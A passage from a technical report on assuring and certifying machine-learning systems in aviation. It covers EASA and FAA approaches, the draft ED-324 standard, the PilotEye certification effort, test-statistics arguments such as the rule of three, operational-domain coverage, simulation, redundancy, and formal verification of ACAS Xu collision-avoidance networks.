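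A good argument for this is that many light aircraft have no traffic detector, so even a camera that finds only 90% of gliders may save lives. If the evidence demanded for level C makes the camera too expensive to sell, those pilots will still have only their eyes to find traffic. The weakness is that someone has to estimate the benefit before there is much experience in service. That estimate depends on how often the camera misses aircraft and how pilots behave with it, and a lower assurance level would reduce some of the evidence about the camera. EASA's idea of "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data, could help estimate the miss rate. It would provide less evidence about whether pilots look outside less often once they have the camera, at least if they cannot see its output during the trial.

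### Monitoring after approval

Halldale reports that the NPA would require organisations to choose measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep records that investigators can follow. EASA also suggests that authorities ask how an operator would notice data drift, misuse and cyber threats.

To measure errors, an operator needs to know the right answers. For a camera that detects air traffic, these can come from ADS-B, the radio signal many aircraft use to broadcast their position. If the camera marked 960 of 1,000 recorded encounters with broadcasting aircraft, its measured detection rate is 96%. A fall to 90% over the winter would suggest that something had changed, perhaps the light or the state of the lenses.

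But the camera is most valuable for finding aircraft that do not broadcast. If both the camera and the pilot miss a glider with no transmitter, nobody records an error. Monitoring would show how well the system finds aircraft that other equipment can already detect, and the operator would have to assume that its performance on the rest changes in the same direction. Having people search a sample of recorded video would give better evidence, at considerable cost.

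When monitoring reveals a problem, the developer can retrain the network, but retraining changes its weights. A version that finds more gliders may miss more balloons, so the developer needs to repeat the earlier tests as well as the ones for gliders.

### When an AI tool needs approval of its own

Aviation companies also use AI away from the aircraft, for example to sort inspection photographs or help engineers prepare certification documents. EASA proposes that organisations should qualify such a tool, to a level that matches the risk, if they rely on its outputs for safety-related work without fully and independently verifying them. The proposal extends a principle that already applies to tools used to develop airborne software.

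The word "fully" makes this requirement demanding. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 photographs of engine parts and flags 200 as possibly cracked, and an inspector checks only those 200. Any cracks the tool missed would be in the other 9,800 photographs, which no inspector has checked. The company is relying on the tool's results to treat those parts as sound, so it should qualify the tool. It could avoid this by having inspectors examine every photograph, but then the tool would save little work.

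Independence can be just as difficult. An inspector who sees a photograph labelled "sound" may look less carefully than one who sees only the photograph. EASA recognises that people may trust AI too much, so a reviewer's signature should not be enough to show that a check was independent. The test is sensible, but EASA set it out in a conference paper as what the rules should do. Waller lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate part of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027.

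### The unfinished industry standard

EASA's objectives describe what a developer must show, and the agency expects industry standards to supply some of the detail on how. The main candidate is ED-324/ARP6983, which a joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is still writing. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft limited to supervised models that finish learning before they enter service. Developers could use it up to level C, but not where their safety assessment calls for level A or B.

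The draft groups the trained model with the data processing it needs and calls the result a "machine learning constituent". The new standard covers what happens inside the constituent, while existing standards still cover the aircraft, the surrounding systems and the ordinary software. This keeps the changes small, but developers must still make sure the surrounding software can handle the model's mistakes.

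The committee also takes a position on whether a network's wrong answer is a design error. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and counts it as correct if it meets its performance thresholds, even if it sometimes gives wrong answers. The engineers who assess the whole system then have to decide whether the aircraft can tolerate those errors. This division of labour is workable, but a network can meet a single threshold even when a group of its errors all occur in the same dangerous conditions.

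The schedule has slipped. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee was planning a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. *WG-114*, the committee's page on EUROCAE's site, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and the discussion of use cases are expected in June 2027, so developers will have to wait for some of the help in applying the standard even if it appears on time. A later issue would cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

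### The United States

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance* is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not set rules for applicants. The FAA recognises the same basic problem as EASA, that "the implementation is learned, rather than designed" (quoted in AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*). According to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, the FAA also distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. EASA makes the same distinction in its proposed ban on learning in operation.

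The FAA does not appear to have proposed a counterpart to EASA's NPA 2025-07, and Military & Aerospace Electronics describes both agencies as still developing guidance. For now, the FAA negotiates with individual applicants. It agreed on a method for Collins Aerospace's level D network, and it can write an *issue paper* for a project that raises new questions, much as EASA writes a certification review item. This lets the FAA learn from a real product before it sets a general rule, but other developers cannot easily find out what satisfied it.

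The FAA has at least examined the W-shaped process, through a joint research project with Daedalean on a camera system that guides light aircraft to a runway. The project included flight tests, and the FAA published a 140-page report in 2022. Daedalean says one aim was to find out whether the process could meet the intent of future FAA policy. If the agencies eventually accept the same evidence, a manufacturer will not need to build two cases for one network.

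### PilotEye

PilotEye has taken these methods furthest into a real certification project. It uses cameras and neural networks to find other aircraft, including gliders and drones that carry no transmitter, and alerts the pilot. Daedalean developed it with Avidyne, an American avionics manufacturer. In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing type of aircraft, and asked EASA to validate it at the same time, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. In April 2022, the project received an issue paper from the FAA and a certification review item from EASA.

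The companies are seeking approval at level C. They fix the networks' weights before installation, so the same picture always produces the same output. This makes testing and investigation easier, but nobody can tell what a network will do with a new picture without running it, so AOPA goes too far in concluding that the system is always predictable. AOPA also reports that PilotEye tolerates some dirt, fog and rain but performs less well as visibility falls. For certification, the companies have to specify how much it tolerates, using limits that a pilot can recognise in flight.

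Daedalean originally aimed to certify PilotEye in 2023. It also planned to certify a landing guidance system that year and upgrade it to level B in 2024 so that it could land an aircraft in an emergency, but the draft industry standard still stops at level C. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* later gave the PilotEye target as the end of 2024 or early 2025, and a largely promotional AIN article then gave it as the end of 2025. According to CAPA's summary, *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that an AI traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, but the summary does not name PilotEye.

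As of October 2026, there appears to be no public report that either regulator has certified it. An outsider cannot tell how much of the delay comes from the technology, the regulators or the business. Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's chief executive, told AOPA that nobody had begun testing the new concepts in practice before this project, so the regulators were working out the process as they applied it. The company's plans may also have changed. Destinus, which makes unmanned aircraft for civil and military customers, completed its $225 million purchase of Daedalean by January 2026, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean* (2026).

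According to the last detailed account, from 2025, PilotEye had passed two of the four audits that regulators use to follow a software project. The first two usually cover the plans and the development work. The third, due to begin that summer, covers verification. For PilotEye, that means showing that the recorded images and test flights are enough to establish how often it will miss an aircraft.

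## How much test evidence is enough?

A long run without a failure is the most direct evidence that a system is safe, but it proves little when the acceptable failure rate is very low.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. Its chance of getting through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n clean hours can rule out any value of p so high that such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

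(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n independent hours with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*.

A test of 1,200 failure-free hours therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 400 per hour, even if the true rate is much lower. If the system fails once during the test, the bound rises to about 1 in 250. Demonstrating the target for a major failure, 1 in 100,000 per hour, takes 300,000 failure-free hours. Demonstrating the target for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion per hour, takes about three billion. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to fly that many hours.

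Two papers from 1993 set out the general argument for conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini point out that such targets are still reasonable. At one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

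Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that if testers start with no opinion about a system, a run without failures should leave them expecting an even chance that it will run for as long again without failing. For example, 1,200 hours without a failure justify even odds on the next 1,200. To conclude after 1,000 such hours that the system will probably last a million, testers must have more or less believed it before they began.

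A good development process might justify that belief. But by the same kind of reasoning, a method that has succeeded n times out of n has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. Ten successes out of ten give 11 in 12, which is far too weak to support a claim of one in a billion. Apparently no safety-critical product has yet been approved using learning assurance, so n is zero and the formula gives one half.

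A failure during testing raises the bound, and once developers fix the cause, they have a different system to test. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, and the rare ones that remain take longer to find and improve reliability less when fixed. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only evidence against that is another long run without failures. Developers who retrain a network have even less reason to count test hours from the old version.

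Running tests faster than real time helps more when a system receives inputs less often. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so the number of cases to test is enormous. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could reach the one-in-a-billion target in 1.3 years if each case took a tenth of a second to run. They consider this optimistic because slow systems usually do more work on each input, and testers must also check each answer. Still, a lander that chooses its site once per descent is closer to the slow system, and its designers can try thousands of descents, though only in a simulator.

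### From frames to encounters

The rule of three requires independent trials, and consecutive camera frames are not independent. If a network misses a white glider against snow in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, nearly identical one. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 in an hour, but an hour without errors does not justify putting n = 36,000 into the rule and claiming an error rate below 1 in 12,000.

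Statisticians have a standard correction for clustered data. If each encounter has m frames, and the errors in any two frames from the same encounter have correlation ρ, then N frames carry about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose a company records 1,000 encounters of 100 frames each, and ρ is 0.5. Its 100,000 frames then carry about as much information as 2,000 independent frames. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 1,000, one for each encounter. Two encounters with the same glider on the same afternoon are not fully independent either.

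Safety also depends on the outcome of the whole encounter. A detector can miss an aircraft in several frames and still warn the pilot in time, so developers need a way to convert an error rate per frame into a failure rate per encounter. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign.

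The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the camera must be able to detect the sign from 85 metres away. The pilot takes three seconds to react, which uses up 46 metres, and braking at 6 m/s² uses another 20. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the network to find the sign. It gets 12 images in that time, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, in any order.

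The pilot is already supposed to look for signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a target rate of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. In the safety analysis, dividing that target among the parts of the system and allowing for an average of two signs per flight leads to a limit of 2 misses in 10,000 taxi operations for the learned component.

The system misses a sign when at least seven of the 12 images are misses. If the network misses each image with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of this is

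P(miss) = Σ (12 choose k) qᵏ (1 − q)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

At q = 0.124 the formula gives 2 in 10,000, which is the whole budget. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, so a network that misses one image in ten would be good enough. The system would then miss about one sign in 20,000.

This result depends heavily on independence, which Pai acknowledges the images lack. Suppose one sign in 100 is so faded that the network misses it in every image, while it misses the other signs in about 9% of images. The average is still 10%, but the system now misses about one sign in 100, fifty times the allowed rate. Pai replies that the formula only sets the requirements, and that developers must verify them on realistic, correlated images. This defence is fair only if they verify the miss rate per sign as well as per image, which his list of requirements includes. By the rule of three, showing a rate below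 2 misses in 10,000 takes 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss.

Pai also leaves false alarms to later work and says this omission makes the present requirements too optimistic. Lowering the threshold from six detections to four would reduce missed signs but let more false detections through, so a developer who looks only at misses will set the threshold too low.

### What a generalisation bound promises

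A *generalisation bound* is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can perform on new data than on the data used to measure it. For a fixed model and a test set of n independent examples, one common version is

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

This holds except with probability δ, the chance that the test examples were unusually easy. In Pai's example, the network may miss 10% of images in testing, and the system can tolerate a true miss rate of 12.4%. He uses half of that gap, 1.2 percentage points, as the margin of error and sets δ at 1 in 1,000. The formula then requires 26,393 independent images.

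The formula gives a cautious sample size because it holds for any error rate, including those near 50%, where test results vary most. When the error rate is near 10%, results vary less, and the usual bell-curve approximation requires only about 6,800 images for the same margin and confidence. Pai notes that such alternatives allow smaller samples, provided their assumptions hold. With either method, halving the margin quadruples the number of images.

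The bound holds only under strict conditions, which EASA and Daedalean examined in two joint projects. The first, completed in 2020, studied generalisation largely apart from the computers on which a network would run. The second examined how to keep the resulting guarantees when developers move the network to the aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the second project's report by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), calls it an essential prerequisite that the inputs in operation fit the distribution identified during development, so a bound calculated from summer flights does not guarantee performance in winter.

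Cima and colleagues also warn that developers who try several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee. If a team tests 100 networks and keeps the best, that network may just happen to suit those images. The team can allow for this by dividing δ by 100, which raises Pai's requirement from 26,393 images to about 42,400. The increase is manageable, but the correction is valid only if the team fixed the 100 networks before looking at the results. If the engineers study the images that a network got wrong and retrain it to fix them, they have turned the test set into training data and need a new test set.

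Developers would save a great deal of data if they could derive a bound from the training set alone. The difficulty is that the training algorithm chose the network because it did well on exactly those examples. A simple bound of this kind must therefore hold for every network that the algorithm could have chosen. If there are H of them, the formula becomes

true error ≤ training error + √((ln H + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

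A network with a million weights, each stored in eight bits, has 2 to the power of 8 million possible settings, so ln H is about 5.5 million. With 100,000 training images, the margin is about 5.3. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate is below 530%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to 5% would take more than a billion images.

Large networks often do well on new data anyway, so the simple bound leaves out something about how training works. Researchers have derived tighter bounds by accounting for which networks the training algorithm tends to find, and some of these are informative. But they are often still much looser than a measurement on separate test data, so a well-kept test set is usually more useful for certification.

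Even a tight bound limits only an average, so developers still have to look for conditions in which the errors cluster.

### Covering the operational domain

EASA wants the test data to be both representative and complete, and these aims can conflict. A representative set contains each condition as often as it occurs in operation, as the statistical bounds require. If low sun over snow occurs in one encounter in 10,000, a representative set of 10,000 encounters will contain about one example. A complete set must include enough examples to test that condition properly, so the average score on the set no longer estimates the score in service. Developers need either two sets or a record of how common each condition is in operation, which they can use to weight the results.

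Measuring completeness requires a description of the domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish the list of variables and their ranges from the relationships between them. Experts can often write down the ranges, such as the altitudes at which an aircraft will fly. Relationships, such as how landing speed depends on the weather, are harder to write down. A description that gives only ranges includes combinations of values that never occur.

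Their method builds the description from recorded data instead. It treats each recorded set of conditions as a point and places a smooth bump of height 1 over it. A new set of conditions gets a score between 0 and 1 that depends on how close it is to those points. If two nearby points contribute 0.5 and 0.4, the combined score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. The new conditions count as inside the domain if the score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers decide how often they can accept wrongly excluding valid conditions, then calibrate it on data they have held back. If they also have examples known to lie outside the domain, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until it excludes those examples.

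This method can represent a curved or broken region, which a box around the data cannot. It also produces the same domain regardless of the order of the data, so an authority could reproduce it. Christensen and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the volume of the calibrated region converges to the volume of the true region as data accumulate.

Developers would need to watch for circularity in this method, because a domain drawn around the data will look well covered by those data. The domain shows where the vehicle has been, but someone still has to establish that the vehicle will not go elsewhere. The method also cannot reveal a variable that nobody recorded.

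Coverage is difficult because each added variable multiplies the number of combinations to test. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* illustrates this with VerticalCAS, a research system that recommends climbs and descents to avoid a collision. The paper divides the other aircraft's relative altitude into 100 bands, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time until they are closest into 60. With nine possible previous advisories, that makes 55,296,000 combinations.

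The team first assumed that the other aircraft stays level and left out the previous advisory, which reduced the total to 192,000. The aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53 feet per second, and a near collision means coming within 100 feet vertically. So with ten seconds left, an aircraft more than about 630 feet above or below the other cannot get that close. The team then removed such cases and those in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416.

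Its 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered only 2,001 of those combinations, or 2.6%. The low figure is unsurprising because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but it shows that the size of a dataset can be a misleading guide to its coverage. The method also lists the missing combinations, which developers can turn into new test cases.

The paper claims that its physical constraints discard nothing relevant to safety. This is convincing for aircraft that cannot reach each other in time, but less so for those moving apart, which are safe only while they keep moving apart. If the network's output wrongly directs a climbing pilot to descend towards the aircraft below, that error creates the danger, and a test set without such cases would not reveal it. The largest reduction, from 55 million to 192,000, also came from narrowing the problem, even though real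 aircraft do climb and descend towards each other.

The team counts a combination as covered once it contains a single data point, and says this does not show that the network behaves correctly there. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 1% in each of the 76,416 combinations would require 300 error-free trials per combination, or about 23 million in all. Developers can reduce that number by arguing that the network behaves similarly in neighbouring combinations, but then they need evidence for the similarity.

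### When the test data are simulated

A simulator can run twenty-three million trials. Simulation also lets developers test situations that are too dangerous to stage, such as two aircraft meeting head-on at the same altitude. The correct answers are available without hand labeling, because the program sets the position of any glider it draws.

A simulated trial is evidence about real operation only to the extent that the network would make the same mistakes in both. Littlewood and Strigini make this a condition of all reliability testing, requiring test cases to be statistically representative of operational use. A reliability figure measured in one environment does not carry over to another, and a simulator is a different environment from real operation.

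Some simulators are much easier to validate than others. VerticalCAS takes in a few numbers describing how two aircraft are moving, and engineers can compare simulated climbs with recorded ones. A network that processes camera images takes in millions of pixels, any of which may affect its output. For example, simulated aircraft may have sharper edges than real ones, and a network trained on them could learn to rely on those edges. It would then score well on simulated test images, which have the same sharp edges, but do badly in flight.

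The most useful check is to reproduce real flights in the simulator and run the network on both versions. If the network misses a real glider at 2 kilometres but finds the simulated one, the simulation lacks something that matters, perhaps haze. Developers should compare the errors condition by condition, since an overall miss rate of 2% in both could hide too many misses in simulated fog and too few in simulated glare. It also helps to hold back some real flights while adjusting the simulator and use them to test its predictions. People's judgments of how realistic the pictures look are poor evidence, because the network may depend on details that people ignore.

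The rule of three limits what these comparisons can show. Suppose a network misses one aircraft in 10,000 in simulation and none in 300 real encounters. The real encounters show only that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. The remaining factor of 100 depends on the simulator being right about errors too rare to show up in the real flights.

The mix of test conditions also has to match real flights. Suppose the detector misses 5% of aircraft in low sun and 0.1% otherwise. If 1% of encounters happen in low sun, it misses about 1.5 in 1,000 aircraft overall. If 3% do, it misses about 2.5 in 1,000. The correct share has to come from records of real flights, because it cannot be found by running more simulations.

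### Sharing the burden

Engineers usually respond to this arithmetic by pointing out that the model does not have to meet the target alone. Suppose a camera misses one aircraft in 100 and a radar misses one in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same aircraft only once in 100,000 encounters. Showing that combined rate directly would take 300,000 encounters without a joint miss, while showing the camera's own rate takes 300 without a miss. An independent check on the model's output can reduce the amount of testing in the same way.

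The saving depends on failures being independent. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that vote on each answer, each failing once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system then fails about once in 100 million hours. If they do not fail independently, the system's failure probability could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour.

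Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million test inputs. On average, each version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and other researchers found the same in later experiments.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written separately tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million inputs, but the actual rate is once in 10,000, a hundred times worse. Two programs are still better than one, but the improvement is much smaller than independence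 would make it. The same reasoning applies to the paired networks in the runway-sign classifier.

Testing cannot easily show that redundant programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures, and a team that took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate about 300 times too low. To measure the actual rate directly, the team would have to test the whole system for as long as if it had no redundancy.

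Developers therefore have to argue from how the parts work that their failures are independent. A camera and a radar make a better pair than two networks processing the same image, because low sun dazzles a camera but doesn't affect a radar. Even so, a small fibreglass glider can be faint on both sensors.

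## Can a network's behaviour be proved?

Any test, however large, leaves gaps between the encounters it includes, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range. Researchers have produced such proofs for neural networks, mostly small ones that take in a few numbers rather than an image. Each proof covers only the property that someone specified, and it applies only if its assumptions hold.

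### A table too big for the aircraft

Much of this research uses ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Its horizontal logic takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's bearing and relative heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It chooses one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no action, "weak left" and "weak right" mean a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" mean 3 degrees per second.

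*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table behind this choice holds 600 million scores, five for each of 120 million combinations of inputs. It takes up more than 2 GB, even after engineers reduced it by a factor of 180. A version under 120 MB would fit the older computers that aircraft already carry.

The team first trained a single network to reproduce the scores. This cut the storage to 2.4 MB, but running the network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers and about 11,000 weights, and together they take up about as much space as the single network.

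The compression loses some information. The single network chose a different advisory from the table at about 2% of the grid points. In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of small networks allowed 1.85 near midair collisions per 10,000 encounters, about 25% more than the table's 1.47. After the team changed the training, the rate fell to 1.45, although the networks still reversed the direction of their advice more often than the table did. Julian and colleagues acknowledge that even millions of simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour everywhere, and suggest proving properties of the networks instead.

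### Turning a question into linear cases

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for 45 early ACAS Xu networks in *Reluplex*. (Guy Katz, the first author, is not the Katz of *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.) They stated each property as a range of inputs and a claim about the output. In these networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory. Under the first property, the score for "clear of conflict" must be no higher than 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (17 kilometres) away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the drone is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more.

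A program called a solver searches for an exception, which here means inputs within those ranges that give a score above 1,500. If it finds one, the property is false and engineers have an example to study. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in those ranges.

The difficulty comes from the network's hidden units. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Without ReLU, the network would reduce to one linear formula, and a standard method called simplex could answer the question quickly. ReLU consists of two linear pieces, so the solver can consider each unit first as "on", where ReLU's output equals its input, and then as "off", where the output is zero.

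Take a network with one input, x, between 0 and 4, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − 3)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The claim is that the output y never exceeds 2.5. Splitting both units gives four cases.

| First unit | Second unit | Possible x | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 1 to 3 | x − 1 | 2 |
| On | On | 3 to 4 | (x − 1) − 2(x − 3) = 5 − x | 2 |
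| Off | On | None | None | None |

y is at most 2 in every case, so the claim is true for every x from 0 to 4. If the claimed limit were 1.5, the solver would find a counterexample such as x = 3, where y is 2.

A quicker method works out the range of each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, so y cannot exceed 3. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it combines the first unit's value at x = 4 with a value of 0 for the second unit, which occurs only when x is 3 or less. Many verification tools start with quick bounds like these and split cases only where the bounds are too loose.

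Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of "on" and "off" units, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by delaying the splits into "on" and "off" cases. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and at first allows them to be inconsistent. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit only after five repairs have failed. It also narrows the range of each variable as it goes. If a unit's input can only be positive, for example, Reluplex can skip the "off" case. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough, because the narrower ranges settled the rest. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

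### What Reluplex proved and refuted

The team tested ten properties. The table shows six of them, with the total computing time for the networks on which the solver reached an answer.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 4.6 days |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
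| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| Intruder close ahead, moving away but slower than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Unfinished for the 1 network tested | None |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

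The solver proved the other four properties for one network each, taking between 5 and 50 hours per property.

The two properties were false for different reasons. The team decided that the 35 networks were behaving acceptably, because they were trained to favour the previous advisory and might reasonably continue a turn even when the intruder was far away. The requirement was therefore wrong, which took human judgment as well as a solver to discover. The failure after "weak left" was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had already revealed and the solver confirmed. The team planned to retrain the network, after which any proofs about it would have to be run again.

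Katz and colleagues also tested robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the network's advisory. For one encounter, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in the inputs would alter the advisory, but they found a change of no more than 0.05 that did. Such a result applies only to inputs near the encounter tested. They could also prove a version of robustness that covers all inputs at once, but only for small networks.

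Reluplex's 300 hidden units were a large advance, since earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 or 20, but those running times are now out of date. By 2019, a tool called ReluVal could answer 14.8 billion questions about similar but smaller networks in 227 hours of processor time. Each question took only about 55 microseconds because it covered a tiny range of inputs. Current verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, can handle image networks with millions of weights, though usually only for very small changes to a given image. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for collision avoidance that found no tool was both scalable and complete (certain to settle every question).

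### From one advisory to a whole encounter

None of the ten properties is about whether the aircraft avoid a collision. "Strong right" may be the correct advisory now, but the drone can still collide if the network advises "strong left" two seconds later. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that the early networks can lead to collisions, even when the intruder flies straight and the drone follows every advisory immediately.

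A *closed-loop* analysis includes the aircraft's motion, so each advisory affects the next set of inputs. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) analyses two simplified research systems this way, HorizontalCAS (which advises turns) and VerticalCAS. The method has four steps.

1. Divide all possible encounters into small cells, each covering a narrow range of positions and headings or climb rates.
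2. Use a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in each cell.
3. Start with the cells in which an encounter can begin, and calculate everywhere the aircraft could be one second later, given those advisories and the limits on their motion.
4. Mark every cell that overlaps the result, then repeat the calculation from the marked cells.

The calculation stops with a failure if it marks a cell containing a near midair collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal and 100 feet of vertical separation. If the set of marked cells stops changing before that happens, the aircraft can never get that close. Because the method always includes too many possibilities rather than too few, a "safe" result is reliable, but a failure may be a false alarm.

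For HorizontalCAS, the drone flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the encounters into 74.1 million cells. They proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart if the drone turns at exactly the assumed rates and the intruder flies perfectly straight. The proof failed when they let the turn rates vary even slightly. After they retrained the networks to alert more readily, the proof held for turn rates up to 0.2 degrees per second away from those assumed.

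The proof allowed the intruder to turn at only 0.2 degrees per second, so a 90-degree turn would take seven and a half minutes. The model used to build the table allows it to turn five times as fast. The proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, and again when the team added position errors of up to 5%.

The vertical result is less fragile. The proof assumes that the intruder stays level and that the pilot responds to an ordinary climb or descend advisory by accelerating at about 12 feet per second squared. It still holds if the acceleration differs from that by up to 5 feet per second squared, but fails at a difference of 6. At a difference of 5, the guaranteed vertical separation when the aircraft meet is 101 feet, one foot more than the threshold for a near midair collision.

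All of this assumes that the pilot responds immediately, whereas TCAS allows five seconds. With a delay of up to three seconds, near midair collisions become possible even at the nominal accelerations. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) describes a case in which the intruder is slightly above and the system advises a descent. The pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb and passes through the intruder's altitude. The system then switches its advice to "climb", just as the pilot begins to descend. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that prevents a second reversal, and the proof then held for a three-second delay. They studied turn-rate variations only in the horizontal system and pilot delay only in the vertical one, so they did not test the two together.

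The failed proofs were arguably as useful as the successful ones, since they exposed the repeated reversals and suggested a remedy. But a collision-avoidance system can fail such a proof and still be a sensible design. The table was designed to accept a small risk of collision to avoid needless alerts, while the proof fails if any collision is possible, however unlikely. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore had to assume narrower limits on the aircraft's motion than the table's designers did. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers to demonstrate that the assumptions of such a model are valid. For turn rates and pilot delays, that means checking them against flight data.

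### Using the network only where it matches the table

Another approach, called a *safety net*, treats the original table as the specification and makes sure that the complete system gives the same advice. It does not try to prove that the network avoids collisions. Engineers compare the network with the table and store the table's answer wherever the two disagree or the comparison is inconclusive. During flight, the system checks the stored answers first and runs the network only if no stored answer applies.

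Damour and colleagues introduced safety nets in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), which Christensen and colleagues summarise. Damour's team considered encounters in which the aircraft had already lost vertical separation and flew at fixed speeds, and divided them into 304,000 boxes. They used a fast verifier, DeepPoly, to check whether the network's possible advisories in each box matched the table's, then used Reluplex and another solver on the boxes DeepPoly could not settle. In the two best designs, the network agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. The stored exceptions took up 162 kB and 39 kB, but the networks took up 122 MB and 218 MB, so neither design met the 120 MB target.

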